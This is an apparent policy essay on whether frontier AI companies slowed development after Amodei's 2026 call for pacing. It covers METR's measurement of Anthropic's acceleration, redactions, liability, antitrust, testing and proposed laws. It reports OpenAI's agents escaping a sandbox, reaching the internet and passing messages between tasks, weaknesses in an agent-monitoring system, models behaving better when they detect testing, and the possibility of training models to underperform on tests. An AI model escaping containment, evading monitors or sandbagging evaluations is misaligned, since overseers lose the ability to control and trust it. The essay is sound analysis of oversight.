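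Amodei compared a speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles while leaving each side able to deter the other. He thought a country that slowed from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage. The comparison gives reason to hope that countries would agree to a limit, but less reason to hope that they could enforce it, because a missile silo is much easier to recognise from a satellite than a training run.

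### Agreement and objections

Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He also said OpenAI did not need to wait for a new law or an exemption from competition law to work on safety. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) adds that he expected the shift towards safety to have drawbacks but thought it worthwhile. OpenAI put off going public until after 2026 and said it was continuing its safety work.

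President Trump objected that the United States had to beat China, and David Sacks, an investor who has advised him on AI, also objected. The administration later moved some way towards Amodei's plan. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) credits the administration with a hotline to China for reporting AI incidents and a White House Accord on Super Intelligence that recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators.

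Some critics distrusted the company leaders more than their argument for slowing down. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition. The company was also preparing to go public and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf asked why anyone should let the industry regulate itself.

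His suspicion has some logic, because a slowdown that applies equally to everyone prolongs the leader's advantage. If a company is six months ahead and everybody halves their pace, its rivals need a year to reach where it is now. But Amodei also asked for outside examiners and laws, which a company that only wanted to protect its lead would have some reason to avoid.

### What the companies did

| Proposal | Commitment in September 2026 | Progress by early December |
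|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic committed to them, and Altman said OpenAI would follow | Anthropic had begun working with them |
| Common safety standards | General support | Both companies had published proposals |
| Limits on the rate of progress | General support | Separate pauses and delays, but no common limit |

Companies have moved fastest on hosting evaluators, the measure that demands the least of them. An evaluator takes up some staff time and may find something embarrassing, but does not slow a training run unless the company or a regulator acts on the findings.

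Both companies had already given outsiders some access before September, though the pledge may have made it more regular. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks at OpenAI testing the system that monitors its internal AI agents, and found weaknesses in the version in use up to 21 July. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this. METR also began work at Anthropic a month before Amodei's essay.

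OpenAI paused training again in late September. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that OpenAI's agents had escaped from a secure sandbox the weekend before because the improvements it had made after the Hugging Face attack were not good enough. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes new training environments with no internet connection. The company had set its strongest models to look for ways out, and they found ways to break out of the virtual machines that contained them, reach the internet, and pass messages between tasks that should have been separate. OpenAI then resumed frontier training with stronger defences.

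These pauses are evidence that OpenAI will interrupt profitable work when something goes wrong. They are weaker evidence that it will slow its overall pace, because a company can stop to fix a problem without agreeing to do less, and it may work faster afterwards to catch up.

One pause at OpenAI reportedly lasted 11 days, and Anthropic reportedly delayed training by six weeks. Delays of this length would not change the pace much. A company advancing at twice its old rate would still make about 1.8 times its old yearly progress if it stopped for six weeks in a year, and about 1.9 times if it stopped for 11 days. It would have to stop for six months of every year to get back to its old rate. Short delays may still be worthwhile if the company uses them to fix a particular danger.

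Companies kept releasing stronger models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests of AI ability into one index, gave it a score of 174, five points above the previous best. By 17 November Epoch had found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched it. The releases show that neither company was willing to hold back a finished model at that stage, but not that anyone ignored the call, because both companies had probably done much of the work on these models before September. Anthropic's pause on releases came three weeks after Fable 5.2.

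### How METR measured Anthropic's pace

The best evidence on speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. METR interviewed around 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

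METR based its conclusions largely on evidence that it could not publish. The public part of its case rests mainly on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. METR plotted the scores of Anthropic's models over time, including some that the company had not released, and compared the slope since October 2025 with the slope from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny gives the results:

| Analysis | Recent pace compared with the earlier pace |
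|---|---|
| Main analysis of test scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

The confidence interval makes the main result look more certain than it is. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval allows for errors in each model's score but not for METR's choice of which models to include. Most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well, and METR's team was not unanimous. The scores also come from tasks with clear right answers, so progress on messier work may have been slower.

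Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could suggest that progress jumped once, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model, and otherwise continued at the same rate as before. The data no longer fit that explanation when unreleased internal models are included.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's acceleration. It guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October, although other factors had probably mattered a lot in late 2025. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of training on its own, though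 staff saw early signs that it might soon.

Cotra estimated how much AI must be helping researchers if it has doubled the pace of progress. Progress comes from more computing power and from better methods. If each used to supply half of it, and computing power is growing no faster than before, then methods must be improving three times as fast for the total to double. Better methods require researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that gives the two equal weight, tripling the output with the same computing power takes nine times as much work. Cotra allows for uncertainty about the speed-up and initially puts the increase in work at 4 to 9 times. She then raises it to perhaps 10, because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

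In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said AI made them about 12 times faster, which fits Cotra's estimate surprisingly well. But they voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. Cotra's estimate would also change a lot if experiments depended more on computing power than her model assumes. If the acceleration does feed on itself, a slowdown would have to restrain a pace that is still rising. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

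### What Anthropic removed from the report

Anthropic could redact any non-public information. It removed evidence including estimates of how fast its methods are improving, details of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts for future models. METR could reveal where a redaction affected its conclusions, but not what had been redacted.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The reason is fair, but it fits awkwardly with the rest of Amodei's plan. If a slowdown depends on outsiders verifying it, and the evidence they need would also show developers how to speed up, the public will have to trust the evaluators. METR admits that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed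 that Anthropic had offered a job to one of its team members, who declined, and that a colleague without such a conflict had reviewed the team member's work.

Halfway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached a conclusion on it. The check would have been more relevant to the September pledge than anything in the published report, because Amodei had said the time gained by pacing should go to safety.

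### Why the report cannot test the pledge

METR's November finding cannot show that the companies sped up after the September call for a slower pace. Its main estimate covers about a year of progress up to October 2026, and Amodei published his essay only 47 days before METR finished its work.

If Anthropic had been advancing at twice its old rate and had returned to the old rate on the day of the essay, its average over the year would still have been about 1.9 times the old rate, which matches METR's main estimate. This example assumes that a decision to slow down affects test scores immediately, but developers take months to train and test a model, so the October scores mostly reflect choices Anthropic made before September.

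### Anthropic's own warning threshold

The report is more useful for judging what Anthropic told the public about its pace. Anthropic's safety policy requires it to watch for AI doubling the pace of progress. The risk report it published in August said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite. It gave a central estimate of just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. Brinsa reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

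METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic did not warn investors until November that it was close to the threshold. The warning is some evidence of candour, since it could have put buyers off, but a company selling shares also has legal reasons to disclose such information.

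METR's main figure does not settle whether Cotra is right that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by November. Anthropic's rule compares the current pace with the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research. METR used the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, which may include a slow stretch. If the fastest earlier pace was 20% above that average, an acceleration of 1.9 times would shrink to about 1.6 times. But the rule also counts acceleration that Anthropic expects, and the company may have expected more.

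The delay matters more than the exact measurement. Anthropic's models may have reached a warning threshold in July, but outsiders could not assess the evidence until November, after the company had asked the world to trust it with a slower pace.

### What would companies slow down?

A common limit has to be based on something measurable. OpenAI has proposed that developers coordinate by a measure of model quality, and METR's findings offer some support for this. Anthropic sped up without increasing its training compute any faster, so a limit on the growth of computing power might have missed the acceleration completely. A limit on model quality would apply to progress from any source.

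Quality is harder to measure than electricity or chips, however. Anthropic's best models now answer most of the questions on many tests, so those tests can't show much further improvement. Companies could also train models to do badly on whichever test counted, or hide their best ones. Any such measure would have to cover unreleased models, and evaluators inside each company would have to confirm the scores. Publishing the scores could backfire if rivals learned from them that the race was close, which was the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Companies could instead give the scores to an evaluator, who would reveal only whether each company had stayed within the limit.

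Altman and Brockman set out a broader position on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed a starting point for shared safety standards and wanted to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but they also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". These aims are consistent only if the limit is well above the capability of today's models, so for now it would not require OpenAI to slow down.

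Amodei was more specific in his second essay, also from November. He proposed a law with five elements:

- requirements to assess risks
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators
- a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement
- pacing of frontier AI in general

He listed actions that Anthropic had taken as first steps towards following these principles voluntarily. But he considered a stop or a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the world would lose the benefits. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

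Mowshowitz supports much of the proposed law but complains that Amodei asserts without argument that competent companies can make the risks very small. The whole case for pacing depends on that claim. If careful engineering is enough, a modest delay gives companies time to do it, but otherwise companies that pace themselves will reach the same danger somewhat later. Amodei also admits a tension in his strategy, since leading gives Anthropic more influence on others but also speeds up the field.

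### Sincere, strategic or too soon to tell?

Rivalry could explain why sincere leaders have done so little. In the two-company race, each side prefers a rule that binds both but loses by slowing down alone, and the proposals that have stalled are the ones that need other companies to agree. Leaders have also made some sacrifices, such as OpenAI's delay of its flotation, and Hubinger's reply to Coxon suggests that the alarm inside Anthropic is real. But rivalry is a poor excuse for not doing what a company can do alone, as Altman acknowledged. For instance, Anthropic could have let METR check how it divided its computing power and report only the rough share that went to safety. That number probably wouldn't help a competitor much.

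A more cynical reader would say that the leaders wanted credit for caution without giving anything up. Anthropic called for a slowdown while it was ahead and about to sell shares. OpenAI discussed a pause when it was short of computing power, and its actual pauses followed security failures that it had to fix anyway. If Anthropic's caution had been only for investors, it should have faded once the company had their money, but Anthropic paused releases eleven days after the flotation. This counts in its favour, but only modestly, because it can keep training new models during the pause.

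It is too soon to tell whether progress has slowed since the call. Fewer than three months had passed by early December, and almost all the data on speed come from decisions made before the call. By the summer of 2027, developers should have tested or released models that they began training after September 2026, and an evaluator could repeat METR's analysis on those models alone to check for a slowdown.

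Even a repeat could mislead if it measured only speed. If AI advances enough for Anthropic to move at four times its old pace, and it chooses to move at twice its old pace, its measured pace would be the same as in October. But it would have given up half its possible progress. A company that ran out of good ideas would also appear to be holding back deliberately. An embedded evaluator would need to see which training runs the company was ready to start but put off, for how long and why, and whether the computing power it saved went to safety research or to the next model.

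One test of the companies' sincerity is how they respond to a specific proposed limit that would also bind their rivals. A company that keeps up its pace only because of its rivals should accept the limit, even if the details are imperfect. A company that wants a reputation for restraint without slowing down is more likely to praise pacing in general and find fault with each proposal. Karpf's suspicion would also be much harder to sustain if OpenAI took a clear lead and Anthropic still asked for a slowdown that would preserve that lead.

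## Which outside controls could bind frontier AI developers?

An outside control works best when it addresses the reason a company continues a risky activity. If other people bear the cost of accidents, courts and insurers can shift that cost to the company. If competition keeps companies from slowing down, a common rule lets them all do so. Testing before release helps when a company hides a danger or has never looked for it. Bans and speed limits are for activities that no safeguard would make acceptable. Frontier AI developers already face mild versions of some of these controls, and members of Congress have drafted much stronger ones.

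### Making developers pay

Courts may struggle to decide whether an AI developer was careless, so lawmakers could make developers pay for certain harms without proof of carelessness. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a draft federal bill, the SAFE AI Act, that would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's computers without anyone asking it to, the hospital could claim damages from the developer.

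Liability does less to deter a judgment-proof company, which cannot pay for all the harm it might cause. Compulsory insurance can restore some of that deterrence. In the earlier example, a project earns $2 billion and has a 1% chance of doing $500 billion of damage. A company with $50 billion in assets would go ahead, since its expected liability is only $0.5 billion. If the law made it buy $150 billion of cover first, a fair premium would add $1.5 billion, bringing its expected costs to $2 billion, and the project would only break even. If the law required any more cover, the company would drop the project.

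Insurance could also make the project safer. The company could halve the chance of an accident by spending $0.4 billion, but without insurance this would save it only $0.25 billion. With the cover, a fair premium would also fall by $0.75 billion, so the safety measure would be worth buying. This works only if the insurer can see the measure and judge its value. If the insurer charges every developer the same premium, insurance gives the company no added reason to be careful. The company may even become less careful about accidents small enough for the insurance to cover in full, a problem known as moral hazard.

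*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that insurers are most likely to reduce harm overall when accidents are catastrophic and hurt people other than customers. Unlike customers, these people can't punish a company for faulty products. Trout wants a law that requires cover only for catastrophes and encourages developers to form a single specialised insurer, ideally one they own together. Because each would then pay for the others' accidents, they would have a reason to monitor one another. Trout works for a company in the AI insurance business, though it did not fund the research.

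Nuclear power has the closest thing to such a system. Since 1957, American law has required reactor owners to show that they can pay for accidents. They now buy about $500 million of insurance for each site, and after a large accident every owner would have to contribute to a common fund, for a total of about $16 billion. After Three Mile Island, the owners set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, and their mutual insurer has used the institute's ratings to set premiums. Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. Government inspectors became stricter in the same years, so insurance accounts for only part of the decline.

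Congress capped the liability of nuclear plant owners, and victims of an accident with damages above the cap would have to ask Congress for more money. AI developers could lobby for a similar cap. They could also insure themselves through a subsidiary, but Trout would forbid this because the money would stay inside the company and no outsider would assess the risk. Insurers also have no record of AI catastrophes from which to set a price. The entire nuclear fund is about a tenth of the $150 billion in the example, and no payout would help after human extinction.

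### Permission to slow down together

A company that wants to slow down but fears falling behind its rivals could agree with them that they will all slow down. American law makes such an agreement risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts almost automatically treat a deal between competitors to limit output as illegal.

A safety motive is a weak defence against an antitrust charge. An engineers' association forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering leads to unsafe buildings. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected the argument and said that an exception to the Sherman Act for dangerous goods and services would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute".

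Judges have reason to be suspicious of safety agreements between competitors. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using a joint research programme to delay pollution controls. The carmakers had promised to share their inventions and install new equipment at the same time, so none of them gained by being first. They settled without admitting guilt. AI developers that agreed on common safety measures could end up with a similar pact, in which none of them has to do more than the slowest.

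On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's call for a slower pace, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they allege that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. Such a case is hard to win on public statements alone, because plaintiffs have to show that the companies made an agreement, not just that each reached the same conclusion and acted alike. Since 1961 the Supreme Court has also generally protected competitors who jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would restrict competition. But the plaintiffs' lawyers will look for private messages, and Altman had told his staff that OpenAI might try to arrange a voluntary pause with its rivals.

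Whether companies need an exemption depends on what they want to do:

- Any company can slow down by itself, and all of them can obey a law that slows them down.
- Sharing methods for testing models carries a small legal risk, provided that they keep prices and product plans out of it.
- Agreeing on how fast to improve their models carries a large one, because that is a limit on output.

Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Congress gave similar protection in 2015 to companies that share information about cyber threats. The Justice Department can also tell companies in advance that it does not plan to sue, but customers could still sue and, if they won, collect three times their losses. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts in November, most opposed a formal exemption and preferred guidance from regulators. Guidance should be enough for talks about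 testing, but a binding agreement on the pace of development would probably need a statute.

A broad antitrust exemption would be dangerous because companies allowed to restrict their output might raise prices or keep out newcomers. In Gan's model of the race, though, the rule that maximised the companies' joint profits was also much safer than racing. An exemption should therefore cover only the pace of AI capabilities, expire after a few years and let a regulator read the agreement. Even then, companies could comply in public while racing on unreleased models, and Chinese developers would be free to ignore the agreement.

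### Testing before release

Testing has worked best in medicine. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, kept asking for better evidence of safety. By the time the company withdrew its application, doctors elsewhere had linked the drug to severe birth defects, which affected more than 10,000 babies worldwide.

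The company had still given samples to more than a thousand American doctors as part of a supposed trial. About 20,000 patients took the drug, and at least 17 affected babies were born in the United States. An AI rule that applies only on release leaves a similar gap, because it does not cover a model that a developer uses internally to write code or build its next model. OpenAI's agents escaped during this kind of internal work.

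Regulators can also rely too heavily on the company they oversee. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and Boeing told the agency too little about software that could push the plane's nose down. That software contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. Even an honest AI company may misjudge its models, because some models can detect when they are being tested and may behave better as a result.

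Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, points out that the United States vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public, and argues that it should do the same for the most powerful AI models. Cars are a weaker precedent than the other two, since American carmakers themselves certify that their new cars meet safety standards. Sexton's point about money is stronger. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests AI models, has a budget of $15 million, while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission spends nearly $1 billion.

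The White House changed its position on testing within months. In May 2026 CAISI added testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to its existing ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The agreements were voluntary, and Tom's Hardware's *White House considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release* noted that the government had no legal authority to require such reviews. On 2 June President Trump signed an order that gave the government early access to some frontier models. Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026) reports that the order set the access period at 30 days, down from 90 in earlier drafts, and expressly rejected mandatory licensing.

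By October, however, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the result as a de facto licensing system. Officials had finished the testing framework in August but had not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner could not tell which models it covered, or whether developers could still share models with other governments. A White House task force has since told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, according to Hashim and colleagues.

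This is a bigger change than most people would have predicted in June. But if officials can block a model under rules nobody else can read, they can also favour a company that flatters the president. The next administration can also drop the system without asking Congress.

### Speed limits and bans

A regulator who relies on testing assumes that a model can pass. If nobody knows how to make a certain kind of AI safe, the regulator has to forbid it or slow down the work that leads to it.

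Hashim and colleagues write that the SAFE AI Act is the first federal bill to attempt this directly. It would let CAISI set limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" and require companies to keep a specified level of human oversight. In effect, CAISI could ban fully automated AI research, and therefore full recursive self-improvement.

Limits on inputs have a poor record on their own. Officials in Alaska tried to protect halibut by shortening the fishing season. Fishermen bought bigger boats and raced to catch the fish, and by the early 1990s the season lasted only two or three days a year. In 1995 the officials gave each boat owner a share of the total catch, and the season grew to about eight months. An AI developer with a cap on computing power would similarly look for better methods. A limit on model quality, such as OpenAI has suggested, is closer to a share of the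 catch because both restrict output.

A ban also needs someone who can detect cheating. The 1972 treaty against biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly employed tens of thousands of people to develop such weapons. Countries have complied better with the ban on CFCs, partly because scientists can detect the gases in the air and trace them to a region. A secret training run leaves no such trace, though the data centre it needs is hard to hide.

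Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced development. The libertarian magazine Reason objects that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use. That is a serious problem, because most Americans want slower development without losing their chatbots. But a ban that applied only once a system was clearly superintelligent might come too late. Casar has since prioritised a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, which has the advantage of forbidding a way of working rather than a level of intelligence. To enforce it, regulators would need to know how much of their research companies delegate to AI. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a plan from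 the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation that would give regulators this information.

### What the law required in December 2026

| Measure | Main requirement | Could it stop a model? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's frontier AI law (SB 53) | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents, protect some whistleblowers | No | In force since January 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Test the most powerful models, reduce serious risks, report incidents | Yes, regulators can order a withdrawal | Applies since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 |
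| White House vetting | Let the government examine models before release | In practice | Operating without a statute |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Assessment by independent organisations | Yes | Not law |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Yes | Not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies, safety standards, limits on pace | Yes | Draft |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | No superintelligence, and a pause on advanced development | Yes | Not law |

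Developers have less to fear from current laws than the table might suggest. A violation of California's law costs at most $1 million, or about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, or about $2 billion for Anthropic at that quarter's pace. A board would take a fine that large seriously, but the EU does not require approval before release, and a developer could withhold a model from Europe and sell it everywhere else.

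The original FRONTIER Act of July 2026 shows how a federal system might work. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and places stricter duties on larger developers. The strictest apply to companies with over $5 billion in revenue that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years. Each must hire an independent, government-licensed organisation to assess its safety work continuously. If the assessors find an imminent risk of catastrophe, they must refer it within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who can suspend the model, including its use inside the company.

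Under the bill, a provisional suspension would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, unless the Secretary makes a new finding. Defying an order would cost up to $10 million a day for each violation. This is about half of Anthropic's adjusted operating profit in the third quarter, so a company that expected to win the race might well pay it. Prison is probably a better deterrent, since wilful violations would be a crime.

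The bill is weakest on the ordinary decision to release a model, where its standard is that the expected benefits should outweigh the catastrophic risk. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that this leaves the weighing to companies with a strong incentive to release. According to the summary, officials could raise the bill's thresholds, but it mentions no power to lower them, which would matter if smaller companies learned to build dangerous models cheaply. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that policymakers be able to change both the values of thresholds and what they measure.

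The July bill would also have stopped states from adding their own rules on frontier AI transparency, audits and incident reports. A June draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate plan from September would have done the same and created a power to block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). By December, none of the three leading bills overrode stronger state laws, Hashim and colleagues found. However, the revised FRONTIER Act still contains no binding federal safety standards.

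Congress is a long way from passing any of them. Eleven AI bills got through committee in the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer. All unpassed bills lapse when this Congress ends in early January, so supporters will have to reintroduce them in the next one.

Courts can block a law after it passes. Colorado required AI developers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. In April 2026 xAI sued, and the Justice Department joined xAI's suit two weeks later. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, recounts that the state agreed to pause enforcement that same day, and the court blocked the law three days later. Colorado's legislators then advanced a narrower replacement. A state law on catastrophic risk might hold up better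 in court, but any developer can afford to challenge it.

### Control through chips

AI developers depend on a few suppliers. Nvidia designs most of the chips that train frontier models, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced ones, and a single Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines needed to print the finest circuits. Governments could require a licence to own more than a certain number of chips, or require the chips to report their location. Unlike the other controls, chip controls can reach developers abroad who ignore American law.

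Chip controls have gaps, however. In early December, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about allegations that the company Megaspeed had diverted Nvidia chips to China. Huang said he had not known about it. Developers can also rent chips in another country. Chips already in data centres will keep working for years, so a limit on new sales would slow future growth without stopping current work. Chip controls are therefore better for enforcing an agreed limit over several years than for responding to a sudden danger.

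### Is AI harder to control than earlier industries?

| Feature | Earlier industries | Frontier AI | Control is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit at stake | Up to tens of billions of dollars a year | Companies worth over $1 trillion | Harder |
| Substitutes | Available for lead, CFCs and most asbestos | Today's models, if the limit is on new ones | Easier |
| Producers | A few CFC makers, many sellers of facial recognition | A few in America, several in China | Easier at home |
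| Visibility | Reactors obvious, PFOA hidden | Data centres obvious, their work hidden | Mixed |
| Government support | Changed quickly in Germany | Strong, but less so since the summer | Uncertain |
| Key supplies | Usually common materials | A few chip companies | Easier |
| Copying | Needed factories | Anyone can copy an open-weight model | Harder |
| Speed | Decades | Months | Harder |
| Military interest | Mostly in nuclear technology | Strong | Harder |

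The availability of a substitute is the most underrated of these, because people could keep using today's models if the development of new ones were slowed. But a hospital waiting for a better model has no substitute for it.

Open-weight models are the hardest for regulators to control. A developer that releases a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, lets anyone run it on their own computers and remove its safeguards. DuPont could stop shipping CFCs, but a developer can't recall a file that thousands of people have copied, so a regulator has to examine the model before release. A strict limit on American companies would also do little about a dangerous model whose weights a Chinese developer had released.

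Rapid AI progress weakens nearly every other control. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. At the pace METR measured at Anthropic, developers would make as much progress in that time as they used to make in three years. The bill's emergency powers would start almost immediately, but they would help only if someone noticed the emergency.

Military interest in AI works against restraint because the government that regulates developers is also their customer. Trump ordered voluntary safety reviews in June and within days issued a memorandum to speed up the use of AI across the national security agencies. But armed forces also need systems they can control, so generals may favour strict tests of that control while opposing any limit on what a model can do.

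### The case against tight control

If AI speeds up medicine, delaying it means that some people die who could have been saved. Suppose AI would soon produce a drug that saves 50,000 people a year. A one-year pause would lead to 50,000 deaths, but it would still save lives on average if it cut the chance of human extinction by more than about 1 in 160,000, since extinction would kill eight billion people. If AI would save five million people a year, the pause would have to cut the chance by more than 1 in 1,600. Someone who shares Amodei's fears would accept a pause in either case, provided that the year made AI safer, while someone who thinks the risk of extinction is one in a million would reject it in both.

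Tight rules can also protect the companies they were meant to restrain, because a large developer can spread the cost of lawyers and auditors over more customers. After the EU's privacy law took effect in 2018, websites used fewer outside technology suppliers, and Google at first gained market share from smaller rivals. The FRONTIER Act limits this problem by placing its heaviest duties on the biggest companies, but a challenger that wants to build a frontier model soon becomes big enough to face them. In the Chicago model, a race with fewer competitors is also safer, so a regulator may have to choose between competition and safety.

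Some opponents think government approval is the greater danger. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, called the White House plan for reviewing models "arguably more intrusive" than the oversight Trump had scrapped sixteen months earlier. The secrecy of the current framework gives this objection some force, but published standards and a right of appeal would address much of it.

Companies might also move some of their work abroad. They could keep their staff in California and train models in a friendly country with cheap energy, such as the United Arab Emirates. The US government could limit this by restricting chip exports, and it could apply the same tests to any model sold to Americans, wherever it was trained. Neither measure would affect a developer that makes its own chips and sells nothing in the United States.
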